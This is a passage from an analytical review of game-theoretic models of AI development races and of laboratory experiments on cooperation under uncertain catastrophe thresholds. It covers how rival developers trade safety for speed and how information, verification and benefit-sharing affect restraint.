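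In a race, the curse is worse than in their model. The four less optimistic developers would each have stopped earlier, but once the fifth has gone ahead, by Polborn's reasoning they have a motive to catch up, so one company's error determines how far the whole industry goes.

### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose careful or accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can take over most or all of the mental work that matters economically and militarily. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's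 chance is q, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − q)(A − B) and loses c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and a coordination game if it is smaller. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and q is 30%, the gain is 16.

| A country's expected payoff | If c is 10 | If c is 20 |
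|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 56 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |
| It is careful alone | 34 | 24 |

With a c of 10, both countries accelerate and end up with 50 instead of 60. With a c of 20, fear of catastrophe is enough to make mutual care stable in this model. But each country still prefers to accelerate if the other does, and no value of c changes that, because the second country to accelerate adds nothing to the cost. Abraham and colleagues therefore put much weight on verification, so that each country can see that the other is keeping to their agreement.

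Their model doesn't include the threshold, but if c is the expected loss from accelerating, it depends on how uncertain the threshold is. Suppose accelerating takes a country from 100 to 110, and it would lose 300 by crossing the threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, the chance of crossing it is 10%, c is 30, and the countries are in a coordination game. If the range is 100 to 400, the chance is 3.3%, c is 10, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes from one to the other when the range is about 188 points wide. Experimenters have looked for a similar dividing line in how groups of people behave.

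Doubt about where the danger starts can therefore make a race unavoidable when the countries could otherwise have avoided it. Doubt about how bad a catastrophe would be matters only if it changes the average loss, as is also true for a lone developer that cares only about averages.

The report also models a case where each country keeps the same speed until AGI arrives and earns something from its existing AI in the meantime. In the example where c is 10, a country that accelerates alone has a net gain of 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country will stay careful as long as careful development earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, careful development has to earn at least 6 more per round. A country that stays careful while AGI seems distant may therefore accelerate once both sides think it is close.

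Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI is certain to arrive, and that the two countries are alike and agree on the risks and rewards. Their model therefore doesn't cover a case where one country thinks c is 10 and its rival thinks it is 20. They also assume that two countries accelerating are no more dangerous than one. In the example, if the second country to accelerate added more than 16 to its own expected losses by doing so, it would do better to stay careful even against a racing rival.

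### Uncertainty that favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each can race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that people lose control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of experts. A state that pauses avoids this danger but is more likely to lose to a racing rival. Because a "pause" still ends with one of the states winning safely, it is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban.

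C is the cost of losing control, measured in units of what a safe win is worth, and σ (sigma) is what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. If the two states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing, their formula for when a mutual pause is stable becomes

C ≥ (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) / 0.3 − 1

The table gives the results for the two values of σ in their diagrams.

| σ | Chance that a racing state beats a pausing one | Mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is above |
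|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 0.76 | 2.16 |

When the cost C lies between the values in the last two columns, the states are in a coordination game, where a mutual pause and a race are both stable. Doubling σ halves the C at which they can sustain a pause, and reduces the C at which a race stops being stable even more sharply. A pause is also easier to sustain when victory is less valuable. If the loser still gets 30% of the winner's benefit and σ is 0.1, a mutual pause is stable once C reaches 0.81.

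In Roussel and colleagues' model, one of the two states always wins, however large σ is, so σ measures how hard it is to predict the winner. A larger σ acts like a lower α in Polborn's model, because extra speed makes less difference to who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, and conclude that such doubt widens the range where a pause is rational. Their formulas support that conclusion only for doubt about who will win. If superintelligence might be impossible, the prize and the catastrophe would both become less likely by the same factor, and the choice between racing and pausing would not change. σ also doesn't measure uncertainty about the danger threshold, so the paper doesn't contradict the finding that a wider range of possible thresholds can break restraint.

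The last column of the table has no counterpart in the models by Polborn and by Abraham and colleagues, where a mutual race is always stable. The difference arises because Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's safety matters, so a state that pauses makes the world safer whenever it wins. They admit that a losing state might go on to build superintelligence anyway, in which case the winner's precautions wouldn't be enough unless its AI could stop the loser's.

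A lead can also prevent the two states from both pausing. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and σ is 0.1, the leader prefers to pause at any C above 1.35, even if the other state races. The trailing state keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches 3.56, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

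The paper argues that states increasingly see C as high, citing opinion polls, open letters by researchers and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This is evidence that concern has grown, but it doesn't measure how a government would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

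The model also gives a far more favourable result than Polborn's for players with the same priorities. A π of 0.1 corresponds to a C of 10. At that level, with a σ of 0.1, both states pause whatever the other does, while Polborn's two players with an α of 30 run a 41.7% risk. This is partly because the states in Roussel and colleagues' model face only a single 15% gamble, which isn't worth taking at a C of 10 even if it guarantees victory. Polborn's players would refuse that gamble too, but they can reach a much larger risk through small steps.

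The rest of the difference comes from how much advantage a given risk brings. If Roussel and colleagues' states could also take small steps, each percentage point of risk would initially add 2.5 points to the chance of winning, but it would have to add at least 5.5 to be worthwhile. In Polborn's example, each percentage point of risk adds 18 points where the players stop, and more before that. Nobody has measured this rate for AI companies. It probably varies a lot, since skipping a week of tests may gain very little, while letting a model run the research unsupervised may gain a great deal.

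## When to launch in a race, and what rivals can see

In Polborn's model, players choose once and simultaneously, and each knows how strong the others are. Real developers can launch early to forestall a rival or slow down when the rival does, and they often have to guess how far along that rival is. They can therefore be uncertain about both the rival and the danger threshold, and these two kinds of uncertainty can have opposite effects.

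### What teams know about each other's strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early model of this problem. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds advanced AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster leaves everyone with 0, so if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

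Suppose there are two teams, μ is 2 and e is 1. One team has a capability of 1.5 and the other 1.3. If both know this, the weaker team can threaten to drop all its precautions and score 1.3. The stronger team must then cut its own safety to 0.2 to stay level, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the weaker team's capability were only 0.3, the stronger team could take every precaution and still win.

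If each team knows only its own capability, then in equilibrium each chooses a safety level of half its capability. The stronger team therefore chooses 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%, however close the other team is. Weak teams take the biggest risks, because cutting safety does harm only if the team wins, and a weak team seldom wins.

If teams don't know their own capability, no team can tell that it is weak or that the race is close. In this example, both teams then take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research was close to this case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

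The table gives the average chance of disaster with two teams, from the formulas in the paper.

| Enmity e | Capability range μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for them to know every team's capability or only their own depends on the parameter values. As μ rises, capability matters more and cutting corners less, so the risk falls in all three cases. It falls faster when capabilities are private than when they are public, because a reckless winner then requires every team to be weak, rather than just the top two to be close.

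Adding teams raises the risk except when capabilities are private and μ is large. With private capabilities and an e of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44% if μ is 2. If μ is 5, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because a weak team is then less likely to come first.

In this model, every team knows exactly how much risk a given cut in safety brings, and the only unknowns are the teams' capabilities.

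### When luck helps decide the winner

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager make the outcome depend on luck as well as score in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2023). They add a parameter, m, for how decisive a higher score is. In a race between two states, the one whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 95% if m is 30.

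The two papers agree that ignorance of all capabilities is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own, and that making capabilities public can be more dangerous than keeping them private when the race is very decisive and the rivals are hostile. As m grows without limit, the public version of the newer model becomes the same as the older model. The papers disagree at lower values of m, where Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, this ranking reverses when m is 6.

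A close race is dangerous only if a small lead matters. If two states know they are exactly level, giving up one percentage point of safety adds m/4 points to a state's chance of winning, where m measures how much a lead matters. Given their payoffs, each state chooses a safety level of 2/(em), capped at 1 (full safety), where e is enmity. With an enmity of 0.9, both are fully safe for any m up to about 2.2, but safety is only 37% at an m of 6 and 11% at an m of 20. When capabilities are private, safety rises more slowly as m falls, because weak states still gamble by cutting safety.

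The change at an m of 6 may also be less dramatic than it sounds. When the best score always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% at the same enmity and μ, whether knowledge is public or private. So in this example, a very decisive race removes the advantage of openness without giving secrecy a lasting one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. The first is the missile race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind but couldn't see the true numbers, so it built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The second is the space race, in which the rivals could see that they were close. The United States put up its first satellite four months after Sputnik. In the third case, South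 Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. In the fourth, most states that openly lack nuclear weapons have stayed within the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

There is only one case for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private knowledge, so these examples can show what the mechanism would look like but can't test it. The missile case also involves a build-up of weapons, while the danger in the model is an accident caused by poor precautions.

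An extension that matters more for self-improving AI makes the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, as they might if both run dangerous experiments during the race. Each state then keeps less of the benefit of its own care. With an enmity of 0.9 and no knowledge of capabilities, each state chooses up to 45% less safety.

### Why a bad launch can look better than waiting

In these models, no one chooses when to launch. Uncertainty usually makes an investor wait. Suppose a factory costs 100 and will be worth either 180 or 40, with equal odds, and the investor will learn which in a year. Building now earns 10 on average. Waiting earns 40 on average, before subtracting the cost of a year's delay, because the investor can decide not to build if the value is 40. If the possible values were 210 and 10, building now would still earn 10, but waiting would earn 55.

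A rival weakens this reason to wait, because it may take the prize first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a catastrophe which would strike both sides weakens it further. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of launching, p the probability that the AI is safe and D each side's loss if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

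launching first: pV − (1 − p)D − I

coming second: −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Launching first is therefore better than coming second whenever V is above I/p, however large D is. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back.

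Suppose I is 10 and p is 80%. The table shows how large V has to be for three different purposes.

| Loss D to each side | First is better than second | Launching pays for the launcher | Launching pays for both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the range between the first two values the "suicide region". With a D of 100 and a V of 30, a developer that launches first expects to lose 6, and one that comes second expects to lose 20. If neither launches, each gets 0. A larger D doesn't change the point at which developers are tempted to rush, but it makes a launch in that region far worse.

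The usual argument for pre-emption explains why developers might launch when V is 30, even if both would rather wait. It works backwards from the point where V passes 37.5. Launching is then worthwhile even for a developer with no rival, so each side expects the other to launch and would rather go slightly earlier itself. The other side can foresee this too, and the reasoning repeats until V is down to 12.5. Both sides waiting is therefore fragile if they expect the prize to keep growing, though a lasting agreement not to launch would stop this reasoning. Tan's thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment, with the rival's launch taken for granted, rather than from a full model of timing.

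The cancellation also requires that stepping back makes the rival's launch no safer. Tan assumes that safety research raises p over time, so a developer that lets its rival launch later might make the outcome safer for both. If the rival would then launch with a p of 85%, a D of 100 and a V of 30 mean that the second developer expects to lose 15, and launching first is still better. With a D of 1,000, launching first loses 186 and coming second loses 150. The size of the catastrophe then matters again, and a large enough one makes waiting the better choice.

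A bigger potential catastrophe can also favour hurrying. A developer that considers itself more careful than its rival sees launching first as a way to prevent a more dangerous launch. If it puts its own p at 80% and the rival's at 70%, a D of 100 is enough for it to want to launch first at any positive V. When both sides think this way, both hurry more as the potential catastrophe grows. A developer that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to wait. If it put the rival's p at 90%, it would hold back until V reached 25.

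Sharing the prize works better than making the catastrophe more frightening. With a D of 100, guaranteeing the second developer 40% of the prize would eliminate the suicide region and delay the launch until it was worthwhile for the two developers combined. Tan also proposes that a developer put down a deposit and forfeit it if it launches without an independent safety certificate. Fully correcting the incentive would take a deposit of 2D, which Tan concedes nobody could pay if D represents the end of civilisation.

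### Racing ahead of a known safety level

A developer in Tan's model makes only one decision, so it can't respond to what its rival does next. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two companies adjust their speed continuously. Each company can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while the safe level of capability rises at speed g. Since g is below 1, a company that stays at full speed eventually exceeds the safe level.

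Once the more advanced company is above the safe level, both companies face some chance of disaster each year. That chance may jump when the leading company crosses the safe level, and may then grow as it moves further above it. This is a state risk, meaning it comes from being above the safe level, so it continues during a pause until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

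A company's profit is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its profit grows at rate α as it advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival does. If both advance at the same pace, profits grow at rate α − β.

Suppose both companies are exactly at the safe level. Racing means that both go at full speed, and pacing means that both go at speed g and stay safe. If the hazard above the safe level is a constant λ and the companies discount the future at a rate r, then per unit of current profit

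value of pacing = 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

value of racing = 1 / [r − (α − β) + λ]

Pacing is at least as good if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), whatever the discount rate. For example, suppose safety advances at half the companies' top speed and profits grow by 0.1 a year when both race. Pacing halves that growth to 0.05, so the hazard must be at least 0.05, or about 5% a year, for pacing to be as good.

This condition compares two joint plans. To know what each company will do by itself, we also need α and β separately. Let α be 0.3 and β be 0.2. Fudenberg and Koh's theorem then divides hazards into three regions:

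* Below 5% a year, only racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing isn't. A company can always race by itself and do at least as well as it would if both raced, which it prefers to pacing.
* From 5% to 15%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both companies would be better off pacing, but a company that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race too.
* Above 15%, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of circumstances isn't. The upper limit is (1 − g)α. A company with a small lead would rather slow down for a while and stay safe, even though its rival will use the time to catch up.

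The theorem compares these two strategies and doesn't rule out every other pattern of behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh also show that companies in the middle region can keep each other to a safe pace by threatening to race forever if any of them departs from it.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the lower limit would fall from 5% to 2%. Patience also helps if the danger grows the further the companies race, because the worst years come last and an impatient company gives them little weight. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point with each year of racing. At a discount rate of 15%, this is equivalent to a constant hazard of 6.4%, and the companies can sustain pacing. At 30%, it is equivalent to only 3.7%, and they can't.

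If the companies are already above the safe level, they give up growth while they wait for safety to catch up, and the danger continues in the meantime. With a constant hazard of 10% and a discount rate of 15%, they would pause together only if safety could catch up within about 3.2 years. If safety needed longer, both would prefer to race, even in the equilibrium that would otherwise keep them at a safe pace.

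### When a rival's progress shows up late

A threat to race after any departure is useful only if the rival notices the departure. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider companies that keep their models hidden for a fixed time before deployment. A company can then speed up unseen and build a lead, which it keeps even if the rival races as soon as it finds out.

With the same α, β and g as before and a discount rate of 15%, pacing is worth 10 times current yearly profit. The next table compares this with the value of racing and shows how long the lag can be before pacing breaks down.

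| Hazard per year above the safe level | Value if both race | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | pacing is impossible |
| 5% | 10 | none |
| 6% | 9.1 | 1 year |
| 8% | 7.7 | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 6.7 | 5.8 years |
| 20% | 4 | any |

Visibility matters most when the hazard is only slightly above the lower limit. In that range, a company has a reason to cheat if it can hide its progress for two years, but not if it can hide it for only six months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies, such as METR, could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

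However, shortening the lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. In this version of the model, it is an equilibrium for both companies to race, whatever the lag, because a company gains nothing by slowing down if its rival has already taken the frontier past the safe level.

The model also assumes that a hidden AI system causes no danger and earns no profit until it is deployed. If the system were already dangerous while helping to build its successor, cheating might be less attractive because the risk would come before the profit. But the rival would then face a danger it could not see.

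### If nobody knows where the safe level is

Everyone in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see the safe level. Only the date of a disaster is random, and a disaster can happen only while a company is above that level. Assuming a visible safe level is a strong assumption for AI, and the advice to advance exactly as fast as safety does is of little use to companies that can't tell whether they are already above the safe level.

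As a rough extension, suppose the two companies are level and sure that they are still safe, but don't know exactly where the safe level is. It is equally likely to be anywhere from their present position to w units above it, where one unit is a year's progress at full speed. A company can move up a little and then continue at speed g, which keeps its distance from the safe level constant. If it has moved above the safe level, the hazard is 10% a year from then on. With the numbers above, that would halve the value of its future profits.

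If the company's rival never follows, each small step up raises its own profit by 0.3 per unit, but the added risk takes away 0.5/w per unit. The step is worth taking if w is more than about 1.7. If the rival follows at once, the gain is only 0.1 per unit, and w must be more than 5.

| Width of the range | Staying at the bottom of it |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.7 years of progress | each company prefers this even if its rival would never respond |
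| 1.7 to 5 years | stable only if the rival would quickly follow a step up |
| More than 5 years | both companies prefer to move up, even together |

So both companies still want to keep a margin when they are slightly uncertain about the safe level, but a lot of uncertainty can destroy restraint, much as in Polborn's model. In between, restraint depends on how soon each company can see the other move. These cut-offs leave out what the companies might learn later and their chance to retreat, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

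A company above the safe level would be slow to learn that it was, because with a hazard of 10% a year it would still get through the first year without disaster about 90% of the time. Even if it suspected a mistake, it wouldn't know how long to pause.

If the companies disagreed about the safe level, one that honestly believed it was higher would advance faster, and its rival might mistake this for cheating and start a race. They could avoid this by agreeing on how fast to advance instead of on where the safe level lies. Each could then check whether the other was keeping to the agreed speed, though that speed might still be too fast.

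### Sharing discoveries with a laggard

A leader may be able to keep a rival out of the race by giving it some of the rewards. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, compare such a bargain to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons receive civilian nuclear technology and agree not to build bombs. In their model, two states accumulate AI discoveries. Each discovery is useful in itself, and one of them will turn out to be the breakthrough that wins the race, but neither state knows which. All research also risks accidents that harm both states.

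Under the bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the bargain, both go back to racing. The laggard gets useful technology for free, the leader is sure to make the breakthrough first, and accidents are rarer because only one state is experimenting.

Paying the rival to stay out wouldn't work as well as sharing discoveries with it. The leader would move further ahead each year until the rival was no longer a threat, and would then have no reason to keep paying. The rival can foresee this and would refuse the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the rival close enough to return to the race.

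The size of the gap determines whether each side wants the bargain. If the everyday benefits of AI are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up or accepts a deal. If those benefits are larger and much depends on the breakthrough, the two sides may agree only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race and a leader three discoveries ahead prefers not to share, so they agree only at a gap of two. If the everyday benefits are very large, they don't agree at any gap.

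Hostility between rivals can also change the effect of the gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of that work, a wider gap increases the risk if the two sides are very hostile, so learning that a rival is far behind isn't always reassuring.

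Not knowing where the breakthrough lies probably helps sustain Stafford and Trager's bargain. They assume that every discovery has the same chance of being the breakthrough, so the leader never learns that it is nearly there. A leader that knew it was one step away would have much less reason to keep sharing, and a laggard that knew this might resume its research beforehand. In their model, though, reaching the unknown point wins a prize, and there is no level of capability at which catastrophe begins.

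### What it would help rivals to know

Evidence about where the danger begins is the kind of information most likely to slow a race, because it gives rivals a common place to stop. This conclusion rests mainly on comparing models. In Polborn's model, players stop just short of a threshold they know, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, companies can follow a safe level they can see. Neither paper studies what happens when rivals gradually learn where the danger begins. Such evidence also wouldn't always slow them down. If companies in the earlier example learned that the yearly hazard above the safe level was 3%, not the 6% they had feared, they would lose their reason to hold back.

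Knowing how close a rival is can make a developer more cautious or less. Tan expects that reliable monitoring would let a developer take its time while its rival was clearly years behind, but would make it sprint when the rival was about to launch. This argument is informal, but it fits the results of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues for very decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues also show that the result is easily reversed, with openness becoming safer than secrecy if luck matters enough. Nobody has measured how decisive the race for advanced AI is. Companies also can't easily reveal their position only when the gap is wide, since rivals would learn to read silence as a sign that the race was close.

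A third kind of information is whether a rival is keeping to an agreed pace. Fudenberg and Koh find that seeing this sooner makes restraint easier, while in Armstrong and colleagues' model a clear view of the rival often makes things worse. The results differ mainly because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. They can react to learning that a rival is close, but they can't offer to stay careful as long as the rival does. Companies that release model after model can make that offer, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide for most of a race. It is a poorer guide near the end, when a single launch might decide the outcome.

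In practice, the three kinds of information are hard to separate. If a test shows that a model can do dangerous research, rivals also learn how capable the model is. An inspector could publish the evidence of danger and confirm that each company was keeping to the agreed pace, while withholding details that would show who was ahead. But rivals could still learn a lot from each other's products.

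## Laboratory experiments with uncertain catastrophe thresholds

Economists and psychologists have run experiments on how people respond to an unknown threshold, nearly all of them designed with climate change in mind. The players represent countries that can pay to cut emissions or keep their money. They don't build anything or win a prize for being first. The experiments are still useful for judging the models of rivalry, because an experimenter can change how much people know about a threshold while keeping everything else the same.

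### Paying to stay safe

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2012), Barrett and Dannenberg divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group, including the buyer. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. Nobody told the students that the game was about the climate.

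Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips. For others, the number was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computerised wheel picked it after they had bought their chips. In half of the groups, the loss was also uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20.

| What was uncertain | Average proposal for the group | Average number of chips bought | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss |
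|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. The other two failed because one student in each bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was unknown, 16 of 20 groups bought so few chips that the loss was certain. The other four had at least an 80% chance of losing, and all four lost.

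Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed more than groups that did, but bought about half as much. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% of students bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2% when nothing was uncertain. Their questionnaire answers suggest they used proposals to get others to contribute. Only 29% proposed 200 chips, the best total for the group. The students explained that a lower target seemed more credible.

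Buying 200 chips would have left each student with €30, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any. With a known threshold of 150, the best result was €32.50, so the uncertainty barely reduced what the group could gain by working together. It mainly changed what each student could gain by not joining in.

The finding that an uncertain loss makes no difference is limited because even the smallest possible loss outweighed what a student could save by not contributing. If a group was on course for exactly the 150 chips it needed, a student who bought none instead of 15 would save €5.25 but lose at least €10. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore didn't test what happens when people think crossing the threshold might be harmless, as some AI developers may.

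### The dividing line

A student who leaves out one of the expensive chips keeps €1 but gives up €0.05 from the group's purchases, for a net saving of €0.95. If the threshold is known and the group has exactly enough chips, the missing chip costs the student €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range 100 chips wide, and the group has enough chips to reach the top, the missing chip raises the chance of losing €15 by only one percentage point. That costs €0.15 on average, so the student is €0.80 better off leaving it out.

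All ten students have the same reason to stop buying expensive chips. Without them, the group can buy 100 at most, which only gets it to the bottom of the range. The cheap chips then don't reduce the risk either, so students who cared only about their own money would buy none. In a range w chips wide, the first missing chip costs €15/w on average, and leaving it out pays if this is less than €0.95. The dividing line is therefore

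w = 15 / 0.95 = 15.8 chips

In a narrower range, the game is a coordination game, because each student wants to buy enough chips if the others do, while in a wider range it is a prisoner's dilemma. The same formula gives the result of about 188 points in the earlier example of two countries deciding whether to accelerate, where crossing the threshold meant a loss of 300 and each extra point of progress meant a gain of 1.6.

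*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested the prediction with ten groups for each of five threshold ranges, all with an average of 150.

| Threshold | Average cost of the first missing chip | Prediction | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
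| 150 | €15 | cooperation | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | cooperation | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | collapse | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | collapse | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | collapse | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, the six groups that fell short of full safety all had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Widening the range by only ten chips, to between 140 and 160, made every group certain to lose. The theory predicts this sharp change.

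The students' behaviour changed less abruptly than the outcome. More than half of those facing the range from 140 to 160 still kept their pledges, and groups in all the wider ranges bought chips, although the prediction was that they would buy none. But a group that bought 135 chips was no safer than one that bought none. The game's rules therefore partly caused the sharp change in outcomes. If the danger had risen gradually, some of the partial effort would have made groups safer.

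The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 match those from 2012, including a single group that reduced its risk by 7%. Both sets probably come from the same sessions, so the two papers are not fully independent. The other three results are new, but with only ten groups for each range, the fall from eight successes to four could be due to chance.

The 15.8-chip limit also depends on the stakes. If the loss had been €95, groups should have been able to cooperate even with the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. If each missing chip had saved €9.50, a range wider than 1.6 chips would have been too wide for cooperation. For AI, the limit depends on how bad a catastrophe would be for a developer compared with what it would gain from another step, so nobody can say that developers will cooperate once they know the threshold to within 10%.

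### Warnings that arrive partway through

If threshold uncertainty destroys cooperation, better information might restore it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people from an Australian university. Participants played in groups of six, and each player started with $40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put $0, $2 or $4 into the group's common fund. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money.

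One set of groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others initially knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that the range was either 70% or 90% narrower.

| Information about the threshold | Average contribution per group | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be $120 | $119 | 90% | 90% |
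| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% | 61% |

The more precise warning brought contributions back to the level of groups that had known the threshold all along, while the less precise one made no reliable difference. However, the rise from 42% to 61% in the chance of avoiding the loss was not statistically significant, so the evidence that a precise warning increases contributions is stronger than the evidence that it prevents catastrophe.

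The 42% is much better than the near-certain losses in Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range, even though the range here was wider. One reason is that the threshold could be very low, so every dollar contributed reduced the risk of catastrophe. Another is that players could watch each other over ten rounds instead of deciding only once.

But groups with the widest range cooperated almost fully. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that such a group did best by giving a total of about $107, for a 44% chance of avoiding the loss. The groups gave $101. Guaranteeing safety would have taken all their money, leaving nothing to protect, so accepting some risk made sense, as it does for a lone developer facing a wide range. The lower success rate came mostly from the cost of safety and very little from selfishness.

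After the warnings, the groups did contribute less than was best for them collectively. With a threshold range from $108 to $132, they should have contributed $132, or $22 each, to be completely safe, but only 20% of groups did. A player in a group heading for $132 could keep an extra dollar and add about four percentage points to the risk of losing $16, which costs 68 cents on average. Individual players therefore still had a reason to hold back, and the groups' average contribution of $124 was almost exactly what we would expect from self-interested players.

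Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that uncertainty may have to fall to somewhere between 30% and 10% of the threshold's value before people act. That comparison mixes two measures, because their precise warning put the threshold within 10% of its expected value in either direction, while Barrett and Dannenberg's range of 145 to 155 is within about 3%. A narrower range helped in both experiments, but the results differ on how narrow it must be.

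The warnings in that experiment also left the expected threshold unchanged. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), Hurlstone, White and Newell tested warnings that raised it. They recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 40 tokens each and similar rules. The threshold was the amount a group had to contribute, so a higher threshold meant that the danger was closer. Some groups first believed that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

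Both warnings increased contributions sharply, but only 28% of groups given the less precise warning and 36% of those given the more precise one reached 150 tokens. When groups had known from the start that the threshold was 150, 64% reached it. When they had known from the start only that it was between 100 and 200, 28% did.

By the time of the warning, many groups had little chance to recover. Each player could give at most four tokens per round, so a group could give no more than 100 in the second half. A group that had given 55 by then needed to give 95 more to reach 150. AI developers who learned late that the danger was closer than they thought might also be unable to undo what they had done. Such warnings could well come late, as the statistical limits on detecting acceleration suggest.

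The 64% is discouraging too, because these groups knew what they had to do. Reaching 150 tokens left each player with an average of 10, compared with 4 if nobody gave anything. The groups that knew the threshold was 100 all reached it, which left each player with 20. Knowing where the danger begins may therefore not be enough if staying safe means giving up most of what the players want.

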